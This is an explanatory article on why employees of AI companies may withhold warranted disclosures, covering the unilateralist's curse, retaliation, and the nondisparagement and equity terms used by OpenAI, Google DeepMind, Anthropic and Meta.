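# Why employees of AI companies may disclose too little: retaliation, nondisclosure agreements and threats to equity

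## What does it mean for AI company employees to disclose too little?

Employees of AI companies often know things about their companies' systems that nobody outside does, such as what a model did in testing, which safeguards failed, or whether a public statement matches the internal document behind it. Disclosure means passing such nonpublic information about a company's conduct or systems to someone outside the normal chain of command, either within the company (a board member, say) or outside it. One worry is that an employee will misjudge and release something that should have stayed private. The opposite worry is that employees will keep quiet when the public badly needs to hear from them, because they could lose their jobs, money or friends by speaking.

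Suppose an evaluator at an AI company runs a routine safety test on a new model and finds that, with some jailbreaking (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), it can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company, which is racing its competitors, adds safeguards that she thinks anyone could defeat, releases the model, and publishes a summary that makes it look as if the test found no problems. Bullock and Arnold (2025) use a similar case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* to argue for legal protection, and they point out that it is far from certain that such a company has broken any law.

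An employee who knows about a problem at an AI company can say nothing, or she can raise it with her manager, which does not yet count as disclosure. Going past the manager to the board does count. She can also report the problem in confidence to a government agency, talk to the press, or resign, with or without explaining why. If she resigns without explaining why, she discloses nothing, and the company loses someone who knew about the problem.

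People who do speak tend to work through these options in order. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025), a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers says they usually raise the concern informally, generally more than once, then try an official channel, and turn to the media only when that fails. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found the same shift from internal to external reporting in well-known cases from 15 industries, though half of the whistleblowers went outside the organisation with their first report, and more than 80% had done so by their last.

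The recipient of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. If the evaluator gives an agency the full test record, officials can press the company for a fix, but if she gives it to a newspaper that prints it, attackers can read the jailbreak too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for transparency in general. It says that publishing the broad facts about a model's risks need not weaken security, but that anyone with details of a specific vulnerability should first warn those who can repair it.

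### Warranted, missing and mistaken disclosures

A disclosure is warranted if its benefit to the public exceeds its harm to everyone, including the company and its staff. This depends on the facts, whatever the discloser believed. An evaluator who misread her own logs may act bravely and sincerely and still do more harm than good. Whether the company broke the law does not settle the question either, because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy, at clear risk to others, without violating any existing law.

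| | Someone makes the disclosure | Nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted** | The public learns of a real problem, at a cost worth paying | Underdisclosure |
| **Not warranted** | Mistaken disclosure, if the discloser acted in good faith | Justified silence |

Underdisclosure is a property of the whole group of people who know about a problem. If forty people know that a test was misreported and one of them reports it properly, there is no underdisclosure, regardless of why the other thirty-nine stayed quiet. A disclosure counts as mistaken only if it was made in good faith, so the term doesn't cover an employee who sells secrets to a competitor.

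How much the public loses when employees stay silent depends partly on whether the information would have come out anyway. In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck's median guess is that a job inside a leading AI company is about as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future. If that is right, much of what insiders know reaches informed outsiders fairly soon. A misreported safety test seems different, because the company has a strong reason to keep it hidden.

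Mistaken silence is also harder to see than mistaken disclosure. A mistaken disclosure produces a news story, an angry employer and perhaps a lawsuit, and everyone can scrutinise the person's judgement afterwards. If forty people know about a misreported test and none of them speaks, outsiders see nothing. Even if the model later causes harm, it may take an investigation to establish that anyone knew. Beri and Baker's sample includes only people who reported successfully, because wrongdoing that nobody reports often never becomes public. They tried to compensate by recording colleagues who knew and chose not to report, but found those records too sparse and imprecise to release.

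Silence leaves no trace, whether or not it is justified. Even a full count of the employees who kept quiet about something would not show how many of them should have spoken. A list of leaks that went badly is also poor evidence about whether employees more often disclose too much or too little.

### The unilateralist's curse

The best-known argument for restraint comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group of people who all want only the common good, any of whom can take a step on their own that will affect everybody. Each person estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, most of the group may see that, but it will still happen if one person overestimates its value by enough. A larger group is more likely to contain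 such a person, and in one of their examples the odds are already about even with four people.

The person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group, which causes trouble even though nobody is selfish or systematically biased. A majority vote would have followed the middle estimate. One of their illustrations is a team of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of the team think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

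Leaks fit the description well, which is why people invoke the curse when they urge restraint on insiders. Any employee with access to a document can release it, colleagues have no veto, and nobody can take it back. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Unilateralist's curse* lists decisions to leak information about weapons technologies among its main examples. The arithmetic in Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, an AI company's rules for keeping dangerous information secret, has the same shape: if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. (That calculation treats every leak as a failure, including any that the public would have been glad of.)

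Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy: a person in this position should become less ready to act alone. She might first pool her information with the others, or consider what being the only one to act would imply about her own estimate. She might also keep her own view but defer to a majority or an existing institution when deciding whether to act. If forty colleagues have seen the evaluator's test results and none has gone to an agency, she may be the outlier. In effect, the principle raises her disclosure threshold, which is how beneficial a disclosure must seem to her before she makes it.

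Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not obviously support them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and would presumably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, draws on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may simply remember the mavericks who turned out well. They also answer, more importantly for AI companies, that if something else already discourages people from acting alone, the curse may have brought the total amount of such action closer to the right level. A norm of conformity would then make matters worse.

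### What the discloser pays

The risk of personal harm can lead employees to disclose too little. The people in the model lose nothing by acting, whereas an employee may lose money, career prospects and friends, and may face legal risks. Some of these harms are retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, blacklisting or other harm that someone imposes on her because she raised a concern.

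Suppose the evaluator correctly believes that a confidential report to an agency would do a great deal of good. As one member of the public, she would receive only a tiny share of that good, but she alone would bear the dismissal and the legal bills. Unless she cares enough about strangers to make up the difference, she stays quiet. Economists would call the benefit to others a positive externality, and would expect too few such reports.

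Personal risk also makes colleagues' silence less reliable as evidence that they think disclosure would be harmful. In the model, forty colleagues who hold back have each judged the disclosure harmful. At a company where speaking out risks retaliation or the loss of equity, all forty may think disclosure would help but stay silent to protect themselves. An evaluator who defers to them would then be mistaking self-protection for a judgment about the disclosure.

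In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) notes that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, and asks whether whistleblowing is therefore beyond the call of duty. If it is, the public depends on people who do more than morality requires, and there may not be many.

The unilateralist's curse still applies when employees risk personal losses by speaking. That risk deters harmful disclosures as well as useful ones, and it deters some employees less than others. An employee with savings, another job lined up or a grievance may be quick to disclose regardless of the merits of the case. Bullock and Arnold, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, still warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Whether insiders speak too often or too seldom depends on the relative strength of these effects. Mistaken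 disclosure becomes more likely when the group is large and its members' estimates of the value of disclosure vary widely, while heavy personal losses make silence more likely.

### Contracts and equity

Contracts are one deterrent to disclosure. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee from sharing confidential information. NDAs have a legitimate use, such as keeping a company's training methods from competitors. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and based on public facts.

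After the evaluator leaves the company, an NDA still stops her from revealing the test results. She can try the released model at home, like any other customer, and write that its safeguards are weak, unless she has also signed a nondisparagement clause. Bullock and Arnold recount that in 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing staff to accept very broad versions of both or lose equity they had already earned.

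A few weeks after that news broke, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism, and not to retaliate against critics by hindering their vested economic benefits. In a passage that The Hill quoted, they also complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. Such complaints continue. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on their speech.

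Equity gives a company a different kind of leverage over employees. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in options and units that can turn into shares. A grant vests (becomes the employee's to keep) in instalments as she works, often over about four years. If she leaves or the company fires her, she normally loses whatever has not yet vested. That can be a lot of money, and Transformer's article mentions it as a reason why OpenAI's staff, most of whom the company can dismiss at will, might not trust its whistleblowing policy. An equity clawback goes further, because the company cancels or takes back vested equity, which is pay for work she has already done.

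While a company is private, even vested shares are hard to turn into cash. No stock exchange lists them, and the company can often block a private sale. Holders mainly cash out through tender offers, which are arranged sales of equity. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, reported in August that OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, after tender offers of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Someone who left with vested equity may therefore be wealthy on paper but unable to use that wealth to buy a house or hire a lawyer until the next sale. If the company decides who may take part, it can exclude a critic without cancelling their equity, and people loosely call that a "clawback" too.

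A stock market listing weakens the hold that equity gives a company over its employees. According to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026), the finance chief gave staff that timetable in August, when OpenAI was still private. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its initial public offering had closed. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, though individual holdings surely vary widely. Employees cannot yet sell all their shares, because lock-up agreements bar existing holders from selling for a time and release the shares in stages over about a year (*The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, MarketWatch, 2026). After that, a former employee with vested shares can sell them on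 the exchange without waiting for a tender offer. Equity that has not vested still depends on keeping the job.

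## What did OpenAI's exit paperwork require in 2024?

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned. Leike's first public explanation was two words long, and hardly any former employees would comment. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper offered an explanation for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). She reported that OpenAI had departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity. Five days later Vox published her second report along with many of the documents, so anyone can now check how the arrangement worked.

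### The letter and the release

In its separation letter to an employee who resigned, OpenAI (2024) confirmed her last day and told her she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested units, which were OpenAI's version of shares. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. Employers often ask departing employees for one, usually in return for extra severance pay. The letter did not mention criticism of the company.

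In the release itself, the employee promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date and no exception for true criticism. She also promised to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she would be liable if any of them talked. Since the ban on criticism was one of those terms, she could not tell anyone else why she was keeping quiet. On Piper's reading, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. She also gave up her existing legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.

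In return, she got only permission to keep her vested units, which she had already earned. Because the agreement treated the units as payment for the release, she could lose them either by refusing to sign or by signing and later breaking her promise. If she broke her promise, OpenAI could recover whatever it had paid her under the agreement, expressly including equity, as well as its legal costs. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator.

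She also had to decide quickly. The letter allowed 60 days, but the release expired if she did not sign it within seven days, and she would then presumably have had to ask OpenAI for a new one. Vox reported that one employee asked for another week to review the papers and was reminded of the seven-day limit. When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

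The threat may have had little legal force. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the agreement was completely unenforceable. According to the post, the only warning employees had when they joined was a line about signing a "general release" when they left, and contract law does not generally let one side add surprise terms later without promising something new in exchange. The writer had not seen the contracts and cautioned that California law might differ. The argument may well be good, but an employee who relied on it would have risked losing her equity, and she had only seven days to decide.

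### The holding company's powers

Employees held their units through two linked holding companies. The 60-day rule also appears in the operating agreement of one of them, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April 2023. If a departing employee does not deliver a release in time, her units are reduced to zero. The agreement describes only a general release of claims and does not mention criticism, but it requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI could therefore decide the rest of the wording years later, when the employee had already earned the equity and had the most to lose.

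The agreement gave OpenAI several other powers over the same equity. If it judged in good faith that someone's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, it could remove her, cancel her units and demand back money it had already paid out on them. It could buy out a former employee at any time, for cash at fair market value, and she would then miss any later growth in the company's value. She could not sell to anyone without the company's consent, and OpenAI's management chose who could take part in each tender offer.

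According to Vox, at least one former employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead warned him that he could not join any future tender offer unless he signed. He would have kept his units but been unable to sell them, and OpenAI could still say truthfully that it had not taken back anyone's vested equity. It remained unclear who authorised the warning.

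### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, left without signing the exit paperwork. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, a user proposed that funders should reward him. Kokotajlo replied in the thread, *simeon_c's Shortform*, that the equity he stood to lose was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* later put it at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $350,000.

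Kokotajlo pointed out that even after his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. He could criticise the company, but only using his own opinions and public facts. He said he was not yet sure what he would want to say and did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

Another commenter in the thread responded to that last doubt by asking whether the money would have done more good if Kokotajlo had signed, kept the equity and given it away. An employee can therefore have unselfish reasons to sign, especially if she expects to have nothing damning to report. Someone else replied that signing should probably disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety, especially in policy, so anyone who hoped to do that work would lose more by signing than by refusing.

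Kokotajlo seems to have kept his units. simeon_c later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to give them back, while OpenAI says it never took anyone's units. Either way, Kokotajlo expected to lose them when he made his choice.

### What the executives had signed

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

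The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted an apology. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

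The signatures make this harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the separation letter that contained the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Altman signed OpenAI's holding company agreement three times, once for the company that managed it and twice as "attorney-in-fact" for its members.

Altman's signatures show that he approved a power to cancel the equity of people who would not sign a release, but he may not have known what the release contained. The release clause is on page 51 of a dense legal document and doesn't mention nondisparagement, and chief executives do sign things they have not read closely. Kwon's signature is harder to explain this way, because the letter he signed is short and states the condition in one plain sentence. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the holding company's papers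 without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress but did not answer directly.

Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, submitted a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and how far he was involved. Markov was one of twelve former employees who asked a federal judge in April 2025 to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had by then moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and his declaration is one person's account, which no court has to accept.

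### Who was free to speak afterwards

Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had signed, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, and that OpenAI wrote to them that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed.

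OpenAI made no equally clear promise about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. OpenAI's $7 billion buyback, reported in August 2026, included former employees. This is consistent with the spokesperson's statement, but some individuals may still have been excluded.

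It was also difficult to find out who had been freed. On 30 May, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by the LessWrong user aysja (2024), suggested adapting a method used by internet companies. A company that fears a secret government warrant can publish a notice that it has never received one and remove the notice if one arrives, which alerts users without mentioning the warrant. Former OpenAI staff could do something similar. If those who were free to speak said so, the silence of the others would more strongly suggest that they were not.

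The post listed at least 12 former employees who now worked on AI policy and 6 who worked on safety evaluations, jobs in which other people might rely on their opinion of OpenAI. Some commenters thought the worry was overblown. One argued that people in such jobs often avoid criticising particular companies anyway, so as not to look partisan, and that it would be unfair to accuse anyone of a breach of trust without evidence that the agreement had changed what they said. Another asked what such evidence could look like, since someone obeying a gag clause and someone with no complaints both say nothing. The second commenter seems right that the public can't tell the two apart, even if everyone on the list behaved well.

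Some of the confusion came from the secrecy clause. One former employee, who had left when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the email releasing him let him criticise the company but not reveal that he had ever been barred from doing so. He wrote back to ask for permission to reveal it, and got it. OpenAI's emails also told some people that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but told others only that it released them from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms. Under OpenAI's release, any change required a document signed by both sides, so it was unclear what an email from the company achieved.

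Piper joined the discussion and was confident that OpenAI had kept its word. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to Piper before the reversal had since confirmed that OpenAI had released them, and so had many others. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked. The known exceptions were mutual agreements, which covered Sutskever and, Piper thought, probably Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI.

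### The complaint to the SEC

By July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces securities law and forbids companies to impede people from reporting violations to it. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to the agency's chair urging an immediate investigation, and on 13 July The Washington Post (2024) published the letter. The lawyer Stephen Kohn (2024) called OpenAI's agreements clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, and potential violations of the law on obstruction of justice in his account of the case, *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*.

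Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports that the complaint mainly alleged that OpenAI's agreements stopped employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any right to a whistleblower award, the share of a penalty that the SEC can pay to someone whose tip leads to it. The letter also objected that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

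The release that Vox published supports only some of this. In it, OpenAI stated that nothing prevented the employee from filing charges with a state or federal agency or giving it information. That seems to contradict the first allegation, although the complaint also covered employment and severance agreements, and earlier versions of the release may have read differently. The exception was also easy to miss, because it came partway through a paragraph about lawsuits, and a later paragraph told the employee not to disclose any confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent. The release more clearly supports the allegation about waiving money. The employee gave up any recovery if an agency pursued a claim on her behalf, though it is arguable whether that wording covers an award paid by the SEC itself.

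Senator Charles Grassley (2024) took up the complaint on 1 August. He asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed the agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how many times since then employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how the company had answered each request. A full account of those requests would be unusually direct evidence of how often the terms hindered employees. The Post reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint. It is unclear whether the agency then opened a formal investigation, and it normally keeps its investigations private.

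### Does "never enforced" mean "without effect"?

Going by the date Kwon gave, the equity provision had been in place for about five years when Piper's report came out. Nobody has published a count of the people who signed. Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure to sign. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* put the number of people OpenAI had stopped from criticising it in the hundreds, which appears to be an estimate. OpenAI said it released "a majority" of past employees, but it wrote to people whether or not they had signed, so its statement is little help in working out how many did.

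The secrecy of these terms is a good example of underdisclosure, since many people knew about them and for years nobody told the public. Once someone did, OpenAI withdrew them and apologised within a week, and the publicity seems to have harmed nothing but the company's reputation. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign probably helped, since he could discuss his choice openly. His comments on LessWrong came before Piper's first report, and simeon_c thought they might have prompted it.

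The case is weaker evidence that the terms hid anything dangerous. Piper's reports did not identify a safety problem that anyone had kept quiet about because they had signed the release. Ordinary confidentiality agreements would have covered most inside knowledge about safety anyway. The ban on criticism still matters a good deal when the public would believe the critic.

Altman's point that OpenAI never clawed back any equity is weak evidence about whether the threat worked, because a perfectly effective threat and an empty one would both result in no clawbacks. A former employee might have $2 million in units and think there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel them if she criticised it. Speaking out would then cost her $100,000 on average, before legal fees, and few people would give up that much to publish a blog post. If everyone in her position reasons the same way, the company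 never has to cancel anything.

Accounts from people who signed are more useful, but mixed. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she had signed the release and had since sold all her OpenAI equity. As far as she could recall, worry about financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought signing had probably affected her in another way, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She listed three bigger obstacles to safety-related criticism: confidentiality agreements, companies' informal power over researchers and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts.

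According to Piper, the overwhelming majority of the people who got OpenAI's email freeing them from the clause made no immediate public comment, which also suggests that the clause was not the main thing keeping them quiet. Some did speak up later, and the brief that the twelve former employees submitted in 2025 accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Under the old terms, anyone among them who had signed the release would have risked their equity by joining the brief.

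The sums at stake have grown since then. Quartz reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested but locked-up equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He was "sort of stressing" about what would happen to it, but suspected that most of his former colleagues did not think much about theirs.

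## Do other AI companies' contracts silence staff, even when unenforced?

OpenAI presented its nondisparagement clause to people who were leaving. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, put one in the employment contracts of at least some British staff, so those staff agreed to it before they had seen anything to criticise. On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported that some of them wanted the clause removed. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

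### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The clause forbids employees to criticise Google publicly, even after they leave, and has no end date (Spider's Web, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, 2026). Wilkins adds that many employees signed it as a condition of getting the job. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers. DeepMind employs about 1,200 people in London, but some may have different contracts, and the clause also covers former employees.

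Staff seem to have paid the clause little attention until Sofia Liguori broke it. Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in May 2023, worked on making electricity grids more efficient and came to oppose Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that before resigning she wrote to her team, asked to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting, which a senior manager refused, posted news articles on internal channels, and joined more than 600 colleagues in petitioning the chief executive against the Pentagon deal. She resigned on 20 October 2026, and The Intercept published her reasons the next day in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

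Liguori had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese that "being sued by Google is different". Journalists had already reported on both contracts, and she had worked on neither, so she could argue much of her case without breaking an ordinary NDA. The nondisparagement clause still applied, and she told the BBC that she had decided to ignore it.

A second DeepMind researcher resigned in October over military work. The two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of people joined a discussion of the clause on an internal platform. Some criticised it openly, and others posted emoji alluding to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

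The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes the staff as petitioning their bosses to remove the clause. Other accounts describe employees only as pressing for its removal, and none gives a signature count, so this may not have been a formal petition. The petition with over 600 names was a separate one about the Pentagon.

### What Google changed

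In the week of the Post's report, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires; it left existing contracts as they were. The spokesperson also said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

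These concessions are narrow. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google removed the section of the new contracts that extended the ban past the end of employment. New hires apparently still agree not to criticise the company while they work there. The promise about enforcement covers only people who have left. Neither change helps a researcher who wants to keep her job and also say publicly that a model is unsafe.

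Existing staff wanted Google to delete the clause from their contracts too. An executive's assurance offers some protection, and a court might well hold Google to it. But anyone relying on it would have to hire a lawyer to find out, and later managers could treat critics differently. Google would lose almost nothing by deleting the clause if it does not intend to use it.

One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That is possible, but companies also copy clauses from old templates without much thought, and if the staff had not noticed what they had signed, some managers may not have either. The intention matters less once people have complained about the clause, because from then on Google is choosing to keep it.

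On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google was looking to amend the existing contracts retroactively, and attributed this to Liguori's campaign. But DeepMind's London staff were also about to vote on forming a union, and Steinhorn notes that the company can't easily replace them. How much Liguori achieved alone is unclear, especially as Google has said only that it changed the terms for new hires "recently".

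### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's use of nondisparagement terms became public about six weeks after OpenAI's. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar agreements and to keep them secret. In early July Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

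McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. Someone who refused to sign would normally give up only severance pay that she had no other right to, whereas departing OpenAI employees stood to lose pay for work they had already done. That makes Anthropic's version much less coercive, though it could still matter to someone who had just lost her job and needed the money.

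According to McCandlish, Anthropic had come to think that even this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. It would let anyone who had signed an agreement with these terms disclose that they had, and would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. This left unclear whether Anthropic might still enforce them against someone who criticised, for example, its treatment of staff or its lobbying.

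McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied in the same discussion that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to reveal that it existed, though Anthropic had since released him. Anthropic, like OpenAI, therefore had at least one former employee who could not explain why he was not criticising it. In October 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, to promise that no nondisparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself.

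### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Companies do sometimes enforce these clauses. Facebook, now Meta, dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of public policy, in 2017, and she signed a severance agreement with a nondisparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses the company's leaders of misconduct towards staff and of being too eager to please the Chinese government, among other things. Meta took her to arbitration, the private process her agreement required for disputes.

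On 12 March, the day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it, to stop publishing or distributing it as far as she could, and to make no further disparaging or critical comments about Meta. The interim order was based on his view that Meta would probably win its contract claim. Her publisher, Macmillan, was not a party to the severance agreement and kept selling the book. Macmillan pointed out that the order did not address whether anything in the book was true.

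If Meta had sued for defamation in an American court, it would have had to show that particular statements were false, and probably that she knew they were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. In arbitration, it needed to show only that she had signed the agreement and then disparaged the company.

In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Meta was seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for every breach and that she was on the verge of bankruptcy. The agreement set that sum for each material violation. According to The Guardian, Meta said she had entered into the agreement voluntarily and had not had to pay anything so far. Meta also called the book a mixture of old news and false accusations, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

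The order did not suppress the book, which became a bestseller, probably helped by the publicity. Meta seems to have gained little, and other companies may conclude that suing a critic is a poor idea. But an employee could reasonably conclude that speaking is risky. Nearly eight years after leaving, Wynn-Williams still faced an order not to discuss her own book and a potential bill that grew with every breach, even though she had the backing of a major publisher, which most engineers with a concern about a safety test do not have.

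### How the contracts compare

| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 | Google DeepMind, UK staff | Meta, Wynn-Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When people signed** | On leaving | Mostly on leaving, for severance pay | On hiring | On leaving, for severance pay |
| **What it forbade** | Disparaging OpenAI, even truthfully | Disparaging Anthropic | Criticising Google | Disparaging Meta, even truthfully |
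| **For how long** | For life | Not public | For life; in new contracts, only during employment | Still in force after more than seven years |
| **What backed it** | Loss of vested equity | Not vested equity; the rest is not public | The possibility of a lawsuit | Arbitration and $50,000 per breach |
| **Whether it was secret** | Yes | Yes, in at least one case | Apparently not | Not public |

A clause against criticising the company affects people differently depending on whether they sign it when they join or when they leave. A new recruit has little reason to object, since she does not expect to fall out with the company and may not want to start by haggling over the clause. She may then forget about it, in which case it can't deter her until somebody reminds her. Someone leaving knows what she is giving up, but may have only a few days to decide and a lot of money at stake.

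Much less is public about other companies. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or a wage violation. That list does not include dangerous AI systems. A planned UK reform has a similar gap, since it will restrict nondisparagement clauses only where they cover harassment or discrimination. It will also not apply to existing contracts, according to Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The Wynn-Williams agreement dates from 2017 and concerns a policy executive, so it is weak evidence about what Meta's AI researchers sign today. There seems to be no reliable public account of what xAI asks of its staff.

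Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked into other leading AI companies and found none with such a restrictive nondisparagement clause. She may be right about current contracts, but this kind of research would miss any clause that people have to keep secret. OpenAI's far harsher terms went unreported for about five years.

### Does an unenforced clause still deter people?

Google's statement suggests a general defence of old clauses, that they do no harm if the company never enforces them. The best test of this comes from noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. Some US states enforce noncompetes. A few, including California, treat nearly all of them as unenforceable, but employers there use them anyway. If unenforceable terms were harmless, Californians with noncompetes would change jobs as freely as those without.

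*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers to study noncompetes. Roughly one in five workers had one, and the share was about the same in states that would not enforce them. Whether or not their state enforced noncompetes, workers who had one were less likely to change jobs, and those who did were more likely to go to a company that did not compete with their old one.

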